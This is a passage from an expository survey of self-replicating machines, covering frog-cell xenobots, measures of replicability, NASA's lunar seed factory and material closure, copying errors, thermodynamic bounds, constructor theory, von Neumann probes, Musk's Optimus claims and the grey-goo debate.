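Replicators can also have living parts, like the one Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard described in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021). They left stem cells from early African clawed frog embryos in salt water, where about 3,000 cells stuck together in a ball. Over about five days, the ball grew cilia, tiny beating hairs that let it swim. The group had named such clusters "xenobots" in earlier work.

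Kriegman and colleagues put twelve of these clusters into a dish with about 60,000 loose stem cells. As the clusters swam, they pushed some of the loose cells into piles. A pile of about 50 or more cells could stick together, develop cilia and become a swimming cluster within about five days. When the researchers moved these offspring to a dish with fresh cells, the offspring made piles too.

Clusters left in their natural round shape replicated for at most two generations. The offspring were usually smaller than their parents and so made smaller piles, until the piles were too small to develop into swimmers.

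The researchers then used an evolutionary algorithm, which tested many shapes in a simulated dish and repeatedly varied the best ones. It produced a C shape, whose opening collects loose cells. The researchers cut real clusters into this shape by hand. These clusters made larger offspring, and replication continued for up to four generations.

The offspring did not inherit the C shape, because the piles round up as they develop. The only difference between clusters that parents passed on was a larger starting size. The clusters have no equivalent of the description on von Neumann's tape, because the cells' DNA does not encode the behaviour of collecting other cells into piles. These cells evolved to form a frog's skin, and in the dish they use their skin cilia to swim.

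The clusters have the least artificial surroundings of all the replicators in this section, which are a dish, salt water and loose cells. They also have by far the most elaborate parts, since each stem cell can stick to its neighbours, specialise, grow cilia and repair itself. Von Neumann's warning about parts that are nearly organisms applies directly to these cells because they came from an organism.

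### How much of the work the replicator does

None of these systems makes its own parts, and they differ widely in how much other help they receive.

| Replicator | Ready-made parts | Where the parts were | Who or what steered | Copying reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lego robot (2003) | Four subsystems, one of them a computer | Fixed places on painted lines | The robot | Offspring also copied themselves |
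| Cube robot (2005) | Identical cubes with motor and processor | Feeding stations that people refilled | The robot | One copy |
| Floating tiles (2005) | Tiles with latches and a program | Drifting at random | Nobody | Copies of a five-bit string |
| Truss Link tetrahedron (2024) | Battery-powered bars | Crawling in place under a slot | An operator | Products one link short of the helper |
| Seal and trilobite (2026) | Identical folding modules | Scattered on the floor | An operator | One copy of each |
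| DNA rafts (2017) | Folded DNA | Loose in liquid | Cycles of heat and light | 24 cycles of near-doubling |
| Frog-cell clusters (2021) | Living cells | Loose in a dish | Nobody | Two generations, or four with a designed shape |

Lipson told The Engineer that self-replication is a continuum rather than a yes-or-no property. Researchers have proposed two main ways to measure it, each suited to a different question.

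Chirikjian's group measures how simple and numerous the parts are. The complexity *C* of a part is a count of its active elements, such as motors and transistors, and of the connections between them. *Concepts for 3D Printing-Based Self-Replicating Robot Command and Coordination Techniques* (2017) gives the group's "degree of self-replication" as

D = (C_min / C_max) × (C_total / C_ave) × (1 / C_ave)

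The first factor compares the simplest part with the most complex one, and it is 1 when all the parts are equally complex. The second is the total complexity divided by the average, which equals the number of parts. The third is higher when the parts are simpler. A machine scores well if it combines many simple parts of similar complexity, and badly if one part has most of the complexity.

In a rough count for the Lego robot and the seal, each motor, sensor and computer is one active element, and the connections are ignored. The Lego robot's treads have one element each, its gripper unit has three (a motor and two light sensors), and its controller has one. The seal has five modules with three elements each (two motors and a computer). But a computer contains far more than one active element, so each computer counts as 1,000 in the second row of the table.

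| Elements counted per computer | Lego robot | Seal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.000016 | 0.005 |

The seal scores higher on both counts, and its lead grows from a factor of two to about 300 when the computers count for more. The Lego robot combines one complicated controller with very simple parts, which lowers its score twice, because the parts are unequal and because their average complexity is high. The absolute scores mean little because they depend so heavily on how one counts a computer.

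The ranking is also odd because an operator steers the seal and nobody has shown that its offspring can reproduce, whereas the Lego robot ran on its own and its offspring could reproduce. The formula depends only on the parts. Chirikjian's group deals with steering separately, by calling a system "replicating" rather than "self-replicating" if an outside agent controls the process even partly. By that definition, the seal, the trilobite and the Truss Links are only replicating.

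Adding up the complexity of the parts can also understate what a machine has achieved. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) gives the example of gears. Each gear is passive and adds little to the count, but gears assembled into a transmission can do something no single gear can. The transmission should then score higher than the sum of its parts.

Bryant Adams and Hod Lipson ignore how a replicator works and ask what difference its presence makes. In *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* (2009) they compare two versions of the same surroundings, one with the replicator in it and one without. They add up how much of the replicator is present over all future time in each version, and define

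self-replicability = log (total presence with the seed / total presence without it)

A value of zero means the seed made no difference, and a negative value means there would have been more copies without it. The value is low if the surroundings would have produced the pattern anyway, and the measure has no separate category for trivial replicators.

Adams and Lipson applied their measure of self-replication to a version of the Penrose blocks in which two loose blocks have a 1% chance of hooking together when they collide. Without a seed, the two possible kinds of pair each end up with half the blocks on average. A seed's score depends on where it starts. With the seed at the end of the row where the collisions start, all the blocks take its form, so the score is log 2, or about 0.69. With the seed at the far end of a very long row, chance pairs use up most of the blocks first and the score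 falls to zero.

The measure does not work for the Lego robot. Treads and controllers will never join by themselves, so the presence without a seed is zero and the ratio is infinite, though another clause in the paper leaves such cases undefined. The ratio would be infinite even if the robot stood still, because it would still compare one robot with none. Adams and Lipson write that the robot's value should be large on its painted floor and about zero anywhere else. That is sensible, but their formula gives this result only if a robot has some chance of appearing unaided.

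The tetrahedra succeeded in three of ten attempts with a helper and one of six without. A crude version of the measure therefore gives log (0.30 / 0.17), or about 0.6. This is close to the value for the Penrose blocks with a well-placed seed, but with so few attempts the true value could easily be zero.

By both measures, a robot of eight cubes would be a better replicator than one of four if it copied itself just as fast. It would score higher in the formula from Chirikjian's group because it has twice as many equally complex parts, and higher in Adams and Lipson's measure because eight cubes are less likely to stack themselves by accident.

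Adams and Lipson also suggest comparing replicators by the poorest surroundings in which each can still copy itself. A living cell needs raw materials and energy, while a virus needs those and a cell as well, so the virus is the more trivial replicator. The Lego robot needs a painted floor but no operator, while the seal needs an operator but no painted floor. The frog-cell clusters need neither, but they do need a dish of 60,000 living cells, so they do better on this test only if such a dish counts as poor surroundings.

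## Energy, errors and raw materials

The Lego robot, the folding seal and the frog-cell clusters all collected parts they had not made, and von Neumann's first machine floated among a ready supply of them. A replicator starting from rock and sunlight would have to make its own parts, power the work and keep its copying errors rare.

### Closure

Closure is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and information that a replicating system supplies for itself. The standard account comes from a summer study that NASA held in 1980, in which a team considered whether a factory on the Moon could build more factories. The team's chapter, NASA's *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982), sets out three requirements:

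- Matter closure means that the system can process materials in every way its own construction requires.
- Energy closure means that it can generate enough energy, in the right form, to power that construction.
- Information closure means that it can direct every step of the construction.

If any kind of closure is incomplete, something vital has to be supplied from outside. A fully closed system still takes in soil and sunlight, but it collects them without help. It also has to make enough of each part, fast enough, because a factory that can make every kind of part may still make too few of one.

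Equipping the factory to make a missing part often means it needs other new parts. If it cannot make ball bearings, the designers add a machine that can, and then the factory has to make that machine's parts too. The NASA team pointed out that the list ends only if each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part. If the average is *m*, the complete list is 1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1/(1 − *m*) times as long as the original. An average of 0.5 doubles the list, and an average of 0.99 makes it a hundred times as long.

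Freitas and Merkle cite Friedman's argument that full closure must be possible because all the factories in the United States can together make more factories. But that system covers much of a continent and employs millions of people. The NASA team acknowledged that nobody knew the smallest set of machines that could sustain itself.

### A seed factory for the Moon

Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe how a 100-tonne seed landed on the Moon would grow into a factory. Five paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight and cast it into basalt slabs for the factory floor. Mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the site and deliver soil to a chemical plant, which extracts the useful elements. Other sections cast and machine parts, and robots assemble them. A roof of solar cells covers the whole factory, which is 120 metres across at first and grows outwards.

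The seed was meant to spend a year setting up, then make its own mass in new equipment every working year. The team chose the mass and copying time as reasonable trial values and checked them against rough estimates. The subsystem estimates added up to a seed of 63 to 146 tonnes that needed 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. The chemical plant's mass was the most uncertain, at 15 to 76 tonnes.

To estimate matter closure, the team calculated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of product. The answer depends on which elements the product contains:

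| Assumed composition of the product | Number of elements | Soil per kilogram for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own factory design | 18 | 45 kg |
| Average materials people use, without fuels | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| Materials that US industry uses | 84 | 2,984 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil were enough for more than 90% closure. Nearly all the digging is for the rare elements in the last few per cent. A seed making 100 tonnes a year would process 4,500 tonnes of soil with the first composition and nearly 300,000 tonnes with the last. The team therefore suggested that it might be cheaper to stop at 90–95% closure and import the rest as "vitamin parts".

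These percentages count only chemical elements. They show that the soil contains enough silicon for a computer chip, but not that the factory could make the chip. A similar figure in the same chapter, 90–96% closure, comes from earlier studies of non-replicating space factories.

### What a small import costs

If every unit builds one copy a year, one seed grows into 1,024 units after ten doublings, with a total mass of 102,400 tonnes. In the team's table, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the long lunar night, so the system reaches this size 22 years after landing.

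The team also gave a faster schedule, in which all the units cooperate on each new one and annual output passes a million tonnes after ten working years. That schedule is too optimistic because its formula gives a lone seed half a year to finish its first copy, although the seed needs a full year to make its own mass.

If 4% of each copy's mass has to come from Earth, each copy needs 4 tonnes of imports. Ten doublings add 1,023 copies, which need 4,092 tonnes in total, or about 41 times the mass of the original seed. The team estimated that four Apollo missions could carry very roughly 100 tonnes, so the imports would take about 160 more missions. Half of the imports would be needed in the last doubling.

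If Earth can send only 100 tonnes a year, the factory can add at most 25 units a year. After the fifth doubling, when it has 32 units, it grows by a fixed amount each year instead of doubling.

Imports also set a minimum cost. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, assumed that delivery to the Moon costs $2 million per kilogram. A one-tonne seed would then cost $2 billion to send, but if it made 1,000 copies, the cost would fall to $2,000 per kilogram of machinery. With 4% imports, the cost could never fall below $80,000 per kilogram. Ellery therefore treats closure of nearly 100% as the most critical issue.

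### Why electronics are the usual gap

Freitas and Merkle quote Friedman's observation that it takes many tons of machinery to produce a few ounces of microchips, which puts chips at the top of everyone's list of vitamin parts, the components a self-replicating machine must get from outside. They put the ratio at about 35,000 to 1 and expect it to be far lower for machines built from individual molecules.

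Ellery puts the cost of a modern chip foundry at about $10 billion and counts around 30 different physical and chemical processes in it. Each process needs its own equipment and reagents, which a self-replicating factory would also have to make. He concludes that a self-replicating system cannot include such a foundry, and so must do without modern computers and high-efficiency solar cells.

*Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* (2022) concludes that making transistors on the Moon is not feasible but that making vacuum tubes, an older technology, is, because the materials are available there. Neural-network circuits would replace the usual central processor, and tiny magnetic rings called cores would hold the program.

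This improves matter closure but makes information closure harder. The NASA team estimated that a full description of the seed would take 272 billion bits, though they thought this was probably too high. If each bit needed a one-milligram core, the memory alone would weigh 272 tonnes, nearly three times as much as the seed. Ellery's approach can work only if the machine has a much shorter description, which is one reason he wants as few kinds of part, material and process as possible.

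Printing could supply some of the simpler electronics. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) describes a project in which engineers are trying to turn lunar soil into conductive inks. The soil is 40–45% oxygen by weight, and extracting the oxygen leaves a metal-rich residue for the inks. Printed conductors would help with wiring and repairs, but they do not replace a processor.

### Printers that print themselves

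A 3D printer seems a natural starting point for a replicator because it can make many shapes from one material. The best-known attempt is RepRap, an open-source printer that can print its own plastic parts. In 2016, Ellery listed the parts it could not print: the metal rods that stiffen it, the fasteners, the motors, the electronics and the sensors. It also cannot assemble itself, mine its own materials or generate its own power.

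Ellery treats the motor as the key part, because lathes, drills, pumps, vehicles and printers are all arrangements of motors. He argued that a printer able to make a complete motor, with its controls and sensors, could make almost any machine. His group tried several designs:

1. The first motor pulled a rotor round with wires that shorten when heated. The rough surfaces of its printed plastic parts caused too much friction.
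2. A version in aluminium and steel worked, but the wires had to heat and cool on every turn, which limited it to about one turn per second.
3. The group then chose a conventional electric motor. Its core consists of thin steel layers separated by insulation, which keeps wasteful currents from circulating in the steel. The group printed the steel layers as a single piece joined by struts, but the struts gave those currents a path.

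Ellery concluded that self-replicating machines were "within reach", but his results show only that part of a motor can be printed. The steel came from a commercial laser printer, and he noted that a replicator would have difficulty building a laser.

Ellery has since worked out more of the chemistry. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), aluminium and silicon come from the mineral anorthite in the lunar highlands, iron and titanium from ilmenite in the dark plains, and nickel, cobalt and tungsten from meteorites and asteroids. The process recycles nearly all its reagents. His slides still include table salt from Earth, but salt is a reagent that the process reuses, so this is a much smaller dependence than importing chips.

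### Copying errors

A replicator with everything it needs can still fail by making mistakes. Suppose that building a copy takes *N* steps, and that each step fails with probability ε, independently of the others. The chance that every step succeeds is

(1 − ε)^*N* ≈ e^(−*N*ε)

The table shows the result for a million steps, assuming that every machine makes one copy per round and keeps working, and that a single error ruins a copy. With no errors, there would be 1,024 machines after ten rounds.

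| Failures per step | Exact copies | Working machines after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0045% | 1 (the original) |
| 1 in 10 million | 90.5% | about 630 |

An error rate that sounds excellent for a workshop can stop replication. The limit is stricter if machines wear out. If each machine makes two copies and then breaks down, the population grows only when more than half the copies work, which requires fewer than about 0.7 failures per million steps.

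Real machines can do better than the formula predicts, because many errors are harmless and the builder can correct others. An inspection that catches 99 out of 100 faults would move a factory from the first row of the table to the second. The NASA design includes inspection at each stage of assembly. Von Neumann's majority-vote scheme for unreliable components can also reduce errors, though its extra parts add steps.

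Errors in the description are easier to control than errors in the machinery. For 90% of copies to inherit a perfect 272-billion-bit description, the error rate must stay below about 4 per 10 trillion bits. Digital storage can achieve this with error-correcting codes, because a slightly damaged 1 is still recognisable as a 1, but there is no equally simple way to restore a slightly bent gear.

### The heat that copying gives off

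The second law of thermodynamics also sets a price for copying. In a 2013 paper, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, the American physicist Jeremy England tried to calculate the minimum by comparing replication with its exact reverse, in which a copy falls apart into the materials that formed it. If replicators multiply at a rate *g* and revert at a rate δ, then

*Q*/*T* + Δ*S* ≥ *k* ln(*g*/δ)

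Here *Q* is the heat released per copy, *T* is the temperature of the surroundings, Δ*S* is the change in entropy inside the system, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The inequality follows from a general rule that a process must produce more entropy the more likely it is compared with its reverse. According to England, a replicator that multiplies quickly and lasts a long time must give off more heat than a slow or fragile one.

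England applied the bound to an RNA molecule that doubles in number every hour and whose chemical links take about four years to break in water. The ratio of these times is about 35,000, and its natural logarithm is about 10.5. This gives a minimum heat release of about 7 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 10 for the actual reaction.

For the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, England needed the probability that a whole cell would turn back into nutrients, an event nobody could observe. He estimated it from how slowly the links in proteins break in water. By this estimate, a dividing cell gives off less than six times the minimum heat, which England considered remarkably efficient.

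The main criticism concerns δ, the decay rate. In *Thermodynamic Dissipation Does Not Bound Replicator Growth and Decay Rates* (2024), Artemy Kolchinsky argued that the ordinary decay of a replicator is not the reverse of its replication. Replication turns one molecule and some raw material into two molecules, so the reverse reaction requires two molecules to meet and one to turn the other back into raw material. A lone molecule that breaks down in water follows a different route and usually leaves different products. Its decay rate therefore has no universal relation to the heat released by copying.

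If Kolchinsky is right, the second law still requires replication to release entropy, but the factor of six for bacteria is not a reliable measure of their efficiency. His objection is strong because England does estimate δ from breakdown in water in his examples.

The bound is little help in designing a factory, where most of the energy goes into digging, melting and refining. At the NASA team's nominal 1.7 megawatts, a working year takes about 540 megajoules for each kilogram of new factory, roughly ten times the electricity a smelter uses to make a kilogram of aluminium. Ellery assumes 2 megawatts for a 20-tonne factory module, about six times as much power per tonne as NASA's figure.

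### Accurate copying without special laws

Von Neumann chose the rules of his grid, and JohnnyVon's designers invented its forces, but a physical machine must copy itself under laws that were not designed for the purpose. In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner argued that exact self-reproduction would be almost infinitely unlikely under typical quantum laws.

The physicist Chiara Marletto answered him in *Constructor Theory of Life* (2015). Constructor theory, which David Deutsch proposed, describes physics in terms of which transformations are possible and which are not. A constructor is anything that can cause a transformation and then cause it again, such as a catalyst. A transformation is possible if the laws of physics set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a constructor could perform it.

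Marletto's argument has five steps:

1. The laws contain no design for an organism. They provide only simple materials and simple interactions, which work imprecisely.
2. No single interaction of this kind can build something as complicated as an accurate replicator, so construction has to proceed through many small steps.
3. Something must determine which step comes next, and it must last through the whole process. This is a recipe.
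4. Small errors will build up unless the machine corrects them. It can correct a recipe made of separate symbols, because each symbol has only a few allowed forms.
5. The offspring needs the recipe too. The parent copies it symbol by symbol, without having to interpret it.

An accurate self-reproducer consists of a recipe and a machine that both carries out the recipe and copies it. This is von Neumann's design, but Marletto derives it from general conditions on physical laws instead of from a particular set of parts.

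The conclusion depends on the word "accurate". Dividing spots and frog-cell clusters reproduce without a recipe, but their offspring vary in size and shape. Laing's self-inspecting machines are a harder case. One of them writes out a temporary description, which fits the claim that accurate construction needs a recipe but shows that the recipe need not be permanent. "Possible" here means only that no law of physics forbids an accurate replicator, so it gives engineers no idea of how large or expensive one would be.

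*Tests of constructor theory* (Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral, 2026) reviews how experiments might test the wider theory. An experiment can test its principles only indirectly, by testing the theories of motion that obey them or by showing that something they forbid is possible. Physicists have already carried out experiments on the theory's accounts of information and irreversible processes.

Marletto and colleagues have not yet tested constructor theory's account of self-reproduction. In a section they call more speculative, they suggest examining whether biological information follows the theory's principles and how life began. They also assume, without proof, that the universe permits a universal constructor.

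### Probes that copy themselves

The most ambitious use of closure is a spacecraft that lands in another planetary system, builds copies from local material and sends them on to other stars. Writers often call it a von Neumann probe, although von Neumann did not propose it. In 1980 Freitas published a design with a 433-tonne seed, more than four times as heavy as the lunar factory.

Self-replicating probes are appealing because their number doubles with each round of copying. Starting from one probe, 37 rounds produce more than 100 billion, enough for one at every star in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. At the lower error rate in the table above, errors would add only about three rounds.

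Ellery argues that if other civilisations have built self-replicating probes, the Galaxy should be full of them, and that astronomers should look for traces in our own solar system. He considers the Moon a better factory site than an asteroid because its gravity makes materials easier to handle and it supplies most of the bulk elements by itself. He expects that a probe would run nuclear reactors there, which would leave unusual isotope ratios in the ground.

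Fuel for those reactors would also be a closure problem. Lunar soil contains about 0.3 parts per million of uranium on average and up to 2 in the richest mapped regions. Ellery models the reactors on the British Magnox design, and the first Magnox reactors each held more than 100 tonnes of uranium. Extracting that much from soil with 2 parts per million would require processing at least 50 million tonnes of soil.

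Nobody has found a trace of a self-replicating probe. Ellery assumes that such machines are feasible, but their absence is equally consistent with full closure being too difficult.

### Musk's robots

In 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said several times that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, would become a self-replicating machine. On 3 February he predicted that Optimus would be the first von Neumann machine and could found a civilisation by itself "on any viable planet" (Finviz, 2026). When asked in June whether SpaceX should build a self-replicating spacecraft, he replied that the first such probe would be "a legion of Optimi combined with solar panels" (The News International, 2026).

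Musk's most precise version, which the investment platform Webull quotes, specifies about a million robots and a gigawatt of solar power. He said this system could copy itself "entirely from local materials" on any planet or moon that is big enough. This is a claim of full closure, so the same requirements apply.

The proposal comes closer to meeting its energy requirement than any other. At the NASA team's rate, a gigawatt would support about 59,000 tonnes of factory doubling every working year, and at Ellery's rate it would run 10,000 tonnes. The robots would still have to make new solar panels on site, and Ellery thinks a replicator could not make high-efficiency cells.

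Matter is a larger problem. Musk's list includes workers and a power supply but no mines, chemical plant or chip foundry. In the same statement he said that a civilisation using all the energy of its star would separately need chip production, but he did not include it in the probe. A million robots could perhaps build a foundry, as people did on Earth, and starting with so many makes closure more plausible than starting with one. But they would first need the tools and materials, and every new robot would need chips.

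Information is also incomplete. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* that Musk said in October that Tesla lacked the data to train Optimus and needed 10,000 to 20,000 robots practising in an "Optimus Academy".

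## The fear of runaway copying

Von Neumann imagined his first machine floating in a practically unlimited supply of parts. He did not ask how fast such machines would multiply, or what would stop them. Those questions came up in the 1980s, when the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed replicators built from molecules and small enough to use ordinary chemicals as parts.

### Drexler's assemblers

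In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described an "assembler", a box of about a million atoms with a robot arm a hundred atoms long. Conveyors bring it fuel and small groups of atoms. A tape of bumpy molecules directs the arm, which puts each group in place, where it bonds on contact.

Freitas and Merkle reprint Drexler's account of how an assembler becomes a replicator. The assembler needs several arms, a tape reader, machinery to process chemicals, a simple computer and a tape with instructions for building all of these. This is the same design as von Neumann's, but with molecular parts. Drexler wrote that the tape also holds instructions for building the tape itself. Taken literally, that brings back the endless regress that von Neumann avoided. To avoid it, the machine would have to copy the tape bump by bump without interpreting it.

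Drexler estimated the copying time as follows:

1. All the parts together come to less than 150 million atoms. He assumed a billion, to be safe.
2. The machine places a million atoms per second, about as many molecules as a fast enzyme can process.
3. One copy therefore takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly as long as a bacterium needs in good conditions.

Each copy also builds copies, so the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds. If only the original machine built copies, it would make 36 in ten hours. The table assumes that all the atoms are carbon, which gives each machine a mass of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms.

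| Time | Doublings | Machines | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 69 billion | 1.4 milligrams |
| 18 hours 20 minutes | 66 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 tonnes |
| 30 hours | 108 | 3 × 10³² | 6.5 trillion tonnes |

The last figure is more than the mass of all life on Earth, which Freitas puts at about 5 trillion tonnes in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000).

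The table assumes that supplies never run out. Drexler imagined his replicator in a bottle of chemicals, which would be used up long before the thirtieth hour. Outside the bottle, he warned, tough artificial "bacteria" could out-compete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Nanotechnology enthusiasts called this the "grey goo problem". The replicators need not be grey or gooey, but the name conveys the idea that something able to wipe out life might be less interesting than a species of crabgrass.

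### Joy's essay

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a wider public with his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He grouped genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together because their products could all copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, "but one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control".

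Joy's second argument was that the new technologies would put mass destruction within reach of small groups or even individuals. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and closely guarded information, but he expected the new technologies to need only knowledge.

He was less sure about the engineering. Physicists had once persuaded him that nanotechnology might never work. He changed his mind in 1999, when a colleague told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical, and he then thought that assemblers were "quite likely within the next 20 years". Nobody built one in that time. A circuit made of molecules is also far from a machine that makes its own parts.

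Drexler had suggested defending the biosphere with an active "shield" of nanomachines that would work like an immune system. Joy objected that the shield could malfunction and attack the biosphere, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. He thought the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", which meant no longer pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, which the 1972 treaty extended to other countries. He admitted that inspection would be harder for technologies that companies develop for profit.

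The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied in October 2000. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the developments were inevitable and called instead for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

### The argument in four premises

Drexler and Joy both relied on three claims, and a possible fourth makes the danger worse:

- Somebody can make a builder general enough to copy itself from whatever it finds.
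- The builder finds suitable raw material almost everywhere.
- The copies multiply without supervision, and nobody stops them in time.
- The copies may inherit changes, so that later generations escape the limits their designer set.

### Can anybody make the builder?

Von Neumann proved that self-replication is logically possible, but not that any particular set of physical parts can do it. The existence of general-purpose computers does not show that physical parts can replicate either, because Cotler and colleagues proved that a world can allow universal computation and still rule out replicators. Living cells are better evidence, since they copy themselves under real chemistry.

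Freitas points out that a runaway replicator could specialise in making more of its own substance, so it would not have to be a universal constructor. He estimates that the smallest workable version would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds.

Freitas's replicator would be difficult to build because it would have to break down every kind of living matter and rebuild it as machinery. The fastest bacteria double in 15 to 20 minutes, but they can use only certain foods and need the right temperature and acidity. Freitas thinks such a replicator could emerge only from long, deliberate effort, or from experiments aimed at creating artificial life, and that it is "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident".

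Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* went further, calling grey goo "a purely imaginary danger" because no assemblers existed and nobody really knew how to build one. The replicators researchers have built since, from robots to DNA rafts, all start from elaborate ready-made parts, so this premise is still the weakest of the four.

### Would it find enough material?

Project Syndicate also argued that assemblers would run out of raw material and, like bacteria, could not travel far without "hitching a ride". Freitas had already analyzed both points.

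Ordinary rock is poor food for replicators because it contains almost no usable energy. Living matter supplies both carbon and energy, and on land it holds about ten times as much energy per square metre as a cloudless day's sunlight delivers. Freitas also considered simpler replicators that eat one uniform substance, such as tyre rubber or the tar in asphalt. Vehicles would spread these machines. He estimated the mass of the world's road asphalt at about 0.6% of the mass of living things.

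Scarce elements would slow the copying. The molecular machines that Drexler and others had designed contain up to 8% sulphur, while the human body contains about 0.2%. A replicator that has to collect sulphur from living matter might therefore take up to 41 times as long to copy itself, so a copying time of 100 seconds would become more than an hour. Designers could reduce this delay by choosing other materials. A shortage of energy would be harder to avoid. Diamond-like machinery stores more energy than the wood or protein it is made from, so chemical energy alone might not be enough to convert all the available carbon.

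Distance is a weaker obstacle. A wind of 10 metres per second would carry replicators from one starting point to the far side of the Earth in a little over three weeks. If somebody released them at a million evenly spaced sites, they would have to travel only about 20 kilometres from each, which would take 40 minutes.

### Would anybody notice?

Freitas calculated that replicators copying themselves every 100 seconds could in theory turn the carbon in the biosphere into more replicators in about 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours. He rounded this to 10,000 seconds, and the estimate does not account for heat.

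Making a kilogram of diamond-like machinery by the methods that engineers can foresee would release about 100 megajoules. If replicators rebuilt all 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter, they would release 5 × 10²³ joules. The Earth can shed extra heat only by getting warmer. A surface about 4°C warmer would radiate roughly 10¹⁶ watts more, so losing all that heat would take

5 × 10²³ J ÷ 10¹⁶ W = 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

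Doing the same job in three hours would heat the surface by hundreds of degrees and burn the replicators' food. Freitas's two-hour figure would require machines that waste about a thousand times less energy, and he knew of no such design.

The 20-month figure is probably too high. It assumes that every kilogram of living matter becomes a kilogram of replicator, but Freitas says only the carbon, 23% of the mass, would end up in diamond-like machines. Correcting for this shortens the time to between four and five months, which still leaves time to respond, but far less.

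Heat would limit the copying early. If the machines copied themselves every 100 seconds and kept the Earth's average temperature below 27°C, they would reach the heat limit when they weighed about 50 million tonnes, or 0.001% of living matter. They would then need 17 more doublings to convert the rest. Freitas estimates that these would take about seven months with the heat limit, compared with under half an hour without it.

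Replicators could avoid attention by working slowly, but would then need many years. They would also have to outpace regrowth, which Freitas thinks could replace between 0.4% and 10% of living matter each year.

Another of his scenarios leaves much less time. "Grey dust" would float in the air, build itself almost entirely from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and run on sunlight. A single machine with a copying time of 46 minutes could within two days produce enough dust to block the sun. Instruments that detect a 1% drop in sunlight would give only three and a half hours' warning. Freitas hoped that sensitive dust monitors would detect the dust earlier. He also designed a defence in which a million sites would each launch 88 kilograms of small robots that sweep the air with nets.

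These robots would not copy themselves, so a faulty one could not multiply, which partly answers Joy's objection to a shield. But somebody would have to make 88,000 tonnes of them in advance. Freitas's conclusion that defenders would have enough warning therefore depends on preparations that nobody has made. He recommended constant infrared monitoring from satellites, research into countermeasures, and an immediate international moratorium on building replicators that forage for themselves. He exempted software simulations, which he considered essential groundwork, and organisms, which existing guidelines covered.

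### Would the copies change?

These calculations do not depend on mutation, because perfect copies would do all the damage. Mutation matters when designers try to make a replicator safe, for example by making it depend on a rare chemical or stop after ten generations. If a copying error removed this limit, all descendants of that copy would inherit the error.

Selection would then favour the altered machines, because they could keep copying when the others stopped. A mild version of this happened in JohnnyVon, where short strands that carried almost no information outnumbered longer ones. But designers can check a digital description for errors, and most random changes to a complicated machine would disable it. Inherited change is therefore easier to prevent than the other dangers, provided the designer wants to prevent it.

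### The judgements of 2004

In Britain, remarks by the Prince of Wales led to newspaper headlines in 2003 about robots turning the planet into grey goo. The government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology. The academies reported in July 2004 that they had found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that nanoscale self-replicating machines were possible, and no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or industry. A member of the working group, writing in Physics World, called the report "a welcome dose of common sense". Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) described visions of grey goo as "probably wide of the mark".

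That was a reasonable basis for deciding what regulators should work on first, but a weaker one for a forecast, because a lack of published work on a machine cannot show that the machine is impossible.

Chris Phoenix and Drexler gave a different reason for reassurance in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". They argued that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient without self-replicating machines, so nobody has a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would need. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, described the alternative as a desktop factory with nanoscale parts, about as mobile as a printer. He called grey goo an "obsolete distraction" and regretted the catchy name. He thought the idea would have attracted less attention with a label such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication".

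Incomplete closure is an advantage in a factory of this kind, because a machine that depends on its owner for materials or instructions stops when the owner stops supplying them. The "broadcast architecture" that Freitas recommends uses the same principle, with builders that receive their instructions from a central source instead of carrying a complete description of themselves.

### Replies to the reassurances

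Phoenix and Drexler's argument is strongest when applied to accidents in ordinary industry. It is weaker for space, where a lunar factory or probe is meant to work far from its owners, so its designers have a reason to build a replicator that needs no help. Such a replicator would still be far from Earth's living matter.

The argument also does not cover a deliberate attack, which Freitas considers the most difficult case. The attacker's machines would first multiply as quietly as possible, then stop copying and start destroying. During the first stage, the defenders have several advantages. They can prepare in advance, their machines do not have to hide or copy themselves, and disabling a machine takes fewer resources than building one. Once the destruction begins, only their preparation remains a full advantage.

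Freitas (2006) restated the risk in *Molecular Manufacturing*, two years after the reports that had played it down. Green Lib Dems' *Will grey goo take over the world?* reports that the Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees, also considered the scenario consistent with all known physical laws. Drexler agreed, writing in 2004 that runaway replication "is not forbidden by physical law". He thought the main danger was how people would choose to use powerful technologies in economic and military competition.

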